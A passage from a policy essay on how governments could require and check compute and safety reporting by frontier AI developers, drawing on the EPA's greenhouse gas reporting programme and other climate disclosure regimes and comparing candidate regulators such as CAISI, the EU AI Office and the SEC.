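Casper and colleagues exempt safety work from compute thresholds to avoid discouraging it. Requiring a minimum share for safety work would give developers a reason to waste compute. Reporting safety work in GPU-hours and staff time beside the share would help readers see what had happened, though developers could inflate those numbers too. Counting the flaws found would reward teams for finding trivial ones. To find out whether the second developer was neglecting safety, a regulator could plant the same hidden flaw in a test copy of each company's model and see whether both teams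 found it.

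## What the regulator needs

A regulator that wanted to plant a hidden flaw in a developer's model would need engineers who know how to do it and a legal right to use the model. It would also need staff to write definitions, run a filing system and question odd figures. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) shows that an agency can do much of this reporting work on a modest budget, and that a government can easily stall it.

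### How the EPA built its programme

Congress gave the EPA $3.5 million in the 2008 budget to write a rule on mandatory emissions reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2023). The rule took effect at the end of 2009. It sets general duties for everybody and a separate method for most industries, because no single formula would work. A cement works gives off carbon dioxide from its limestone as well as its fuel, while a landfill gives off methane from rotting waste. The rule's section for each industry explains how to calculate emissions, how to fill gaps in the data and which records to keep. By 2023 the programme had 46 categories.

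Facilities can usually choose between methods and switch from year to year, as EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* explains. This lets a plant use the meters it already has. AI developers all keep similar logs, so they have less need for a choice of method.

Companies file through a website by 31 March each year, and the agency publishes the data in the autumn. EPA (2015) describes thousands of automatic checks, some written for a single industry. The software runs some before a company files and others afterwards. Staff look at each flag raised after filing and contact the company if the error seems real. The company must then correct the report or explain why the figure is right.

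The EPA considered requiring outside verifiers and decided against it. Companies certify their own reports, and the agency checks them with software. This puts most of the cost of checking on the government, but it also keeps facilities from picking their own checkers. But the software is better at finding mistakes than at finding careful lies. The agency may also audit facilities, though it could never visit most of them in a year.

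For 2021, 7,608 facilities reported 2.7 billion tonnes of direct emissions, and 966 suppliers reported what their fuels and gases would emit when customers used them. The programme covers 85 to 90% of US emissions when both groups are counted.

When the EPA issued its greenhouse gas reporting rule in 2009, it expected the programme to cost the agency about $17 million a year and companies about $72 million a year after the first year. Costs have since risen. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) estimates that ending most reporting would save $303 million a year, including $256 million in oil and gas. If that industry has about a quarter of the roughly 8,200 reporters, reporting costs around $125,000 a year per reporter in oil and gas and less than $8,000 elsewhere.

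The agency's emissions trading programmes, which share some data systems with the GHGRP, give a rough idea of how many staff a regulator would need. In fiscal 2023 they used 63.8 staff-years and $23.8 million to supervise almost 4,300 monitored sources, according to EPA (2024). That is about 67 sources per staff-year. Both totals include running the permit markets, which an AI regulator wouldn't have to do.

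Revising the methods has been the slowest part. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists no change to them between December 2016 and April 2024. In 2013, the UN's climate science panel raised its estimate of methane's warming effect over 100 years from 25 to 28 times that of an equal mass of carbon dioxide, but the EPA adopted the new figure only in 2024.

The oil and gas methods took nearly as long. Alvarez and colleagues showed in 2018 that the EPA's inventory was missing a large share of the industry's methane. The agency tightened the reporting rules in May 2024, but most of the changes first apply to reports on 2025, which no company has had to file yet.

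### A programme in limbo

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end emissions reporting for 46 categories, including power stations, refineries and cement works. Most oil and gas companies would stop reporting until they file data for 2034. The agency argued that the law requires it to collect the data only where a methane charge depends on them, and Congress had just postponed that charge to 2034.

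The EPA also said it wasn't using the data for its own rules. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, object that this dismisses the many other users in federal agencies, states and industry. They warn that the EPA will have less power to collect such data in future if the courts accept its legal argument. An AI law should therefore require the reports in its own text and state that one of their purposes is to inform the public. Otherwise a later official could end the reports by saying the agency has no use for them.

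The repeal proposal is still undecided in early December 2026, but the EPA has twice postponed the reports on 2025. In February it moved the deadline from March to 30 October, by which time it expected to have finished the repeal (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). It had not finished by 8 October, when it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, and announced the change on the filing website (EPA, 2026). The duty to report still exists in law, but for anyone who wants the 2025 figures, the year's delay has had much the same effect as repeal.

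The delays are also spreading to other data. The EPA failed to release its national greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026) describes how the university produced a substitute. Some states are keeping or expanding their own reporting rules, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

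The oil and gas industry pays most of the cost of the EPA's emissions reporting programme, yet it asked the agency to keep it. Companies fought the new methane method instead. Santarsiero obtained records in which one consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, while another expected an increase of about 16%. AI developers might likewise support a reporting law in public while working to weaken its definition of an agent.

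### Four other climate regimes

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 by handing out permits before anyone had verified emissions figures for most plants. National governments relied heavily on companies' own estimates, and companies that expected to need permits had an incentive to estimate high. The first verified reports, in spring 2006, showed that plants had emitted about 4% less than their permits allowed. The permit price more than halved within weeks, and it was close to zero by the end of 2007 because companies couldn't carry the permits into the next phase.

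The EU then tightened the cap, and the system is still running. Christoph estimates that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. An AI regulator can still avoid the same bad start. Suppose a developer claims that 70% of its compute goes to capabilities research when the true share is 60%, and a government then orders a cut of one fifth from the claimed level. The new limit is 56%, so the developer has to cut only 4 percentage points, when an accurate baseline would have required 12. The regulator should therefore collect at least a year of audited reports before any cap is set.

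In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate rule that would have required large listed companies to disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material to investors. The SEC had already dropped a plan to include Scope 3 after heavy opposition. States and business groups sued at once, the SEC suspended the rule the following month, and in March 2025, after a change of government, it voted to stop defending the rule in court. No company has had to file under it. Much of the legal argument was about whether a body that exists to protect investors had the authority to require climate data, and an AI rule from the SEC would raise the same question about data on agents.

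California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions, whether or not they are publicly listed. The California Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, with Scope 3 to follow in 2027. The board promised not to penalise incomplete first reports from companies that made an honest effort. Such leniency seems sensible for the first AI reports too, provided it has an end date.

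A reporting duty that reaches too many companies can end up being cut back, as happened with the EU's sustainability reporting law, adopted in 2022. The law would have covered about 50,000 companies, whose reports could run to hundreds of items. Businesses complained about the cost, and governments worried about competitiveness. In December 2025 the EU agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removed well over four fifths of those originally covered. It also dropped the plan to raise the standard of outside checks on the reports from limited to reasonable assurance.

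A duty on a handful of AI developers would start out narrower than the law the EU ended up with. It should attract less opposition over cost, and no small firm would have to hire a consultant. But if few companies report, few people will be used to the law. The GHGRP has survived so far partly because states, investors and the companies themselves use the data. An AI regulator would do well to give other agencies, insurers and researchers useful figures early, so that they would object if the reporting stopped.

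### Who could supervise the developers

Four existing bodies are plausible homes for AI reports. None has all the powers and skills it would need.

| Body | Powers | Staff | Technical skill | Access to confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries; the state's attorney general can seek penalties | More than a thousand, nearly all working on disasters | New to AI | Receives some; exempt from public records law |
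| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models by agreement with developers; cannot fine them | A few dozen in 2025 | Strong on testing models; no record of auditing compute | Whatever developers agree to share, plus classified intelligence |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and examine models; the European Commission can impose fines | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them on frontier models | Model specialists and an outside scientific panel | Legal right to demand it, with a duty to protect it |
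| SEC | Subpoenas, fines and signed statements from executives | More than 4,000 | Strong on accounts and auditors; weak on AI | Can demand it in investigations; most company filings are public |

California's Office of Emergency Services already receives filings under SB 53 from the companies that would have to report. However, its experience is in responding to emergencies such as fires and earthquakes rather than checking companies' figures. It has begun to recruit. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the office, according to Ziosi and co-authors. They also say California has yet to decide how to triage incident reports. Quarterly compute figures would add to the office's work, and it would need a new law before it could require them.

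CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has staff who understand models, but developers work with it voluntarily. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

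A reporting duty is less exposed to that weakness, because a company must file whether or not the regulator is ready to read the report. The bigger risk is that developers who now lend CAISI their unreleased models may become more guarded if the same office can fine them. To reduce that risk, CAISI could write the methods and advise on unusual figures, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the reports and enforces the law. The bureau drafted the abandoned 2024 plan for quarterly compute reports and already polices exports.

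The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can demand information it needs to check compliance, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission write detailed methods for calculating training compute and energy use, and update the list of technical documents developers must keep. The Commission might be able to add total inference to that list without a new law, although a developer could argue that usage isn't part of a model's technical documentation. The office's staff would be stretched, since they also supervise every other developer of general-purpose models in Europe.

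Securities regulators have the best enforcement tools. An executive who signs a false filing can face personal penalties, and the SEC can also discipline accountants. But a company can avoid most SEC rules by staying private, and after the climate disclosure rule, the SEC is unlikely to volunteer to run the reporting scheme. It would be more useful in a supporting role, comparing the usage figures companies give investors with those they file elsewhere.

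For the United States, the split within the Commerce Department looks like the most practical choice, with California as a backstop. OpenAI's plan would replace state AI laws with federal ones. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal system works, there could be years with neither. States that kept their own emissions rules have been glad of them now that the future of the GHGRP is uncertain. Congress could keep state reporting duties in place until the federal regulator has published its first full year of figures.

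### Few companies, fast change

Five developers are much easier to supervise than 8,000 facilities. A unit of 30 people would have six staff for each developer, compared with one for every 67 sources in the EPA's trading programmes. At those programmes' average cost of about $370,000 per staff-year, which includes software and contractors, the unit would cost around $11 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about two and a half hours. Even if AI engineers cost three times as much, a small levy on developers could pay for the unit.

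The regulator could get to know each company's systems and meet to discuss every unexplained jump. Khan similarly argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government team could carry out assessments faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

Having so few developers would, however, make unusual reports harder to spot. The EPA can compare a refinery with more than a hundred others and question any that looks unusual. An AI regulator could compare each developer with only four others, whose systems are all built differently. It would have to rely more on each developer's own history and on records from cloud companies and chip suppliers.

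The regulator would also recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies. Besides Chen, one person who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has joined OpenAI. An official who hopes to work for a developer soon may be reluctant to press it. Higher pay and a waiting period before officials can take such jobs would help, but a strict one could put good engineers off joining.

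The speed of change is a more serious problem than the number of companies. The GHGRP went more than seven years without revising its methods, but power stations burn coal much as they did in 2009. In seven years, AI went from models that wrote short passages to agents that work for days. Casper and colleagues suggest revising compute accounting every three or six months, and ordinary American rulemaking is too slow for that. Khan notes that binding rules need public notice, time for comment and reasons for each change. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

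Congress could get around much of this by putting different parts of the system in different documents:

- The law itself would say who reports, how often, and that the reports must include inference compute, agents and users.
- A regulation would define terms such as "agent" and "internal deployment", with an ordinary public consultation before each change.
- A technical manual would hold chip conversion ratios, weights for cached tokens and file formats, and the regulator could update it every quarter after a short consultation.

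The regulator should have to publish a reason for each change to the manual. Developers could challenge a change after it took effect, but would have to report under it in the meantime.

Faster procedures can also be used to delay reporting. The EPA's October 2026 postponement was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. A procedure that lets an agency add a new chip to a table within weeks could also let it put off every report for more than four months. The law should set the filing dates itself and allow quick changes only to the manual.

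### Ownership of the standard

Whoever owns the standard decides what counts as an agent or as safety work, and so has some power over how every developer looks. The developers know their systems best and could produce a draft within months through an industry group, but they would be writing the rules for their own reports. Khan warns that any body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, and here that party would nearly always be a developer.

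An environmental group and a business coalition own the GHG Protocol, which makes it more independent than an industry body would be. This arrangement has also made agreement slow, and the next edition is unlikely before the end of 2028. An international standards organisation would probably be slower still, though it could adopt a method once regulators had tried it out.

American financial reporting suggests a better arrangement. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and the SEC recognises them and could overrule the board. A compulsory fee on listed companies pays for most of the board's work, so no company can punish it by withdrawing support. An AI version could have a small board of measurement experts, auditors and engineers who no longer work for developers. Developers' current employees would advise and test drafts but would not vote.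 The regulator would have to approve each edition of the rules before it became binding.

Khan thinks published reports are the part of OpenAI's plan that the government could set up most quickly, since companies and existing laws already provide templates. The reports would still need a fixed list of contents, a timetable, a place to file and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan also wants developers to give a regulator an unredacted copy in confidence. The board could decide what the reports contain, but only a public authority should rule on secrecy, because those rulings would have to weigh the public's interest against a company's.

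### Developers based abroad

American and European rules would cover most frontier developers, but several strong ones are Chinese, and others may appear elsewhere. Governments usually regulate foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their market. The AI Act applies to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, and a developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. SB 253 is narrower because it covers only companies formed under American law, so it can apply to a foreign group's American subsidiary but not to the parent.

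Emissions rules also require importers to report. The EPA can't order a foreign factory to report, but the GHGRP covers companies that import fuels, industrial gases or equipment already filled with refrigerants. The EU's carbon border charge, which began to apply fully in January 2026, requires importers of goods such as steel and cement to declare the emissions from making them. An importer that can't get figures from the producer must use a default value, which is usually set high.

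For AI, the closest equivalent of an importer is a cloud company that runs a foreign model and can report the model's tokens and GPU-hours. These reports would cover the model's use on American or European servers, but not the agents that the developer runs for itself in Shenzhen. Customers could also send requests directly to servers in China, in which case the regulator might see only the developer's app in an app store.

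High default values would do little to close that gap. They work for steel because each assumed tonne costs the importer money, but a foreign developer might not mind if an American regulator overestimated how many agents it runs. Barring non-reporting companies from government contracts or from the market would be a stronger threat. A Chinese developer might still be unable to comply, since the Chinese government could treat detailed compute records as a state secret. The US government might similarly object if an American developer gave the AI Office a list of its internal agents.

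Friendly governments could reduce that problem by accepting each other's reports. A developer would file its full report with its home regulator, which would confirm to the others that the figures had passed its checks and share the totals but not the logs. The home regulator would need to use the same standard as the others and let foreign officials observe some of its audits. For developers in countries outside such an agreement, the regulator should publish an outside estimate with its range of error.
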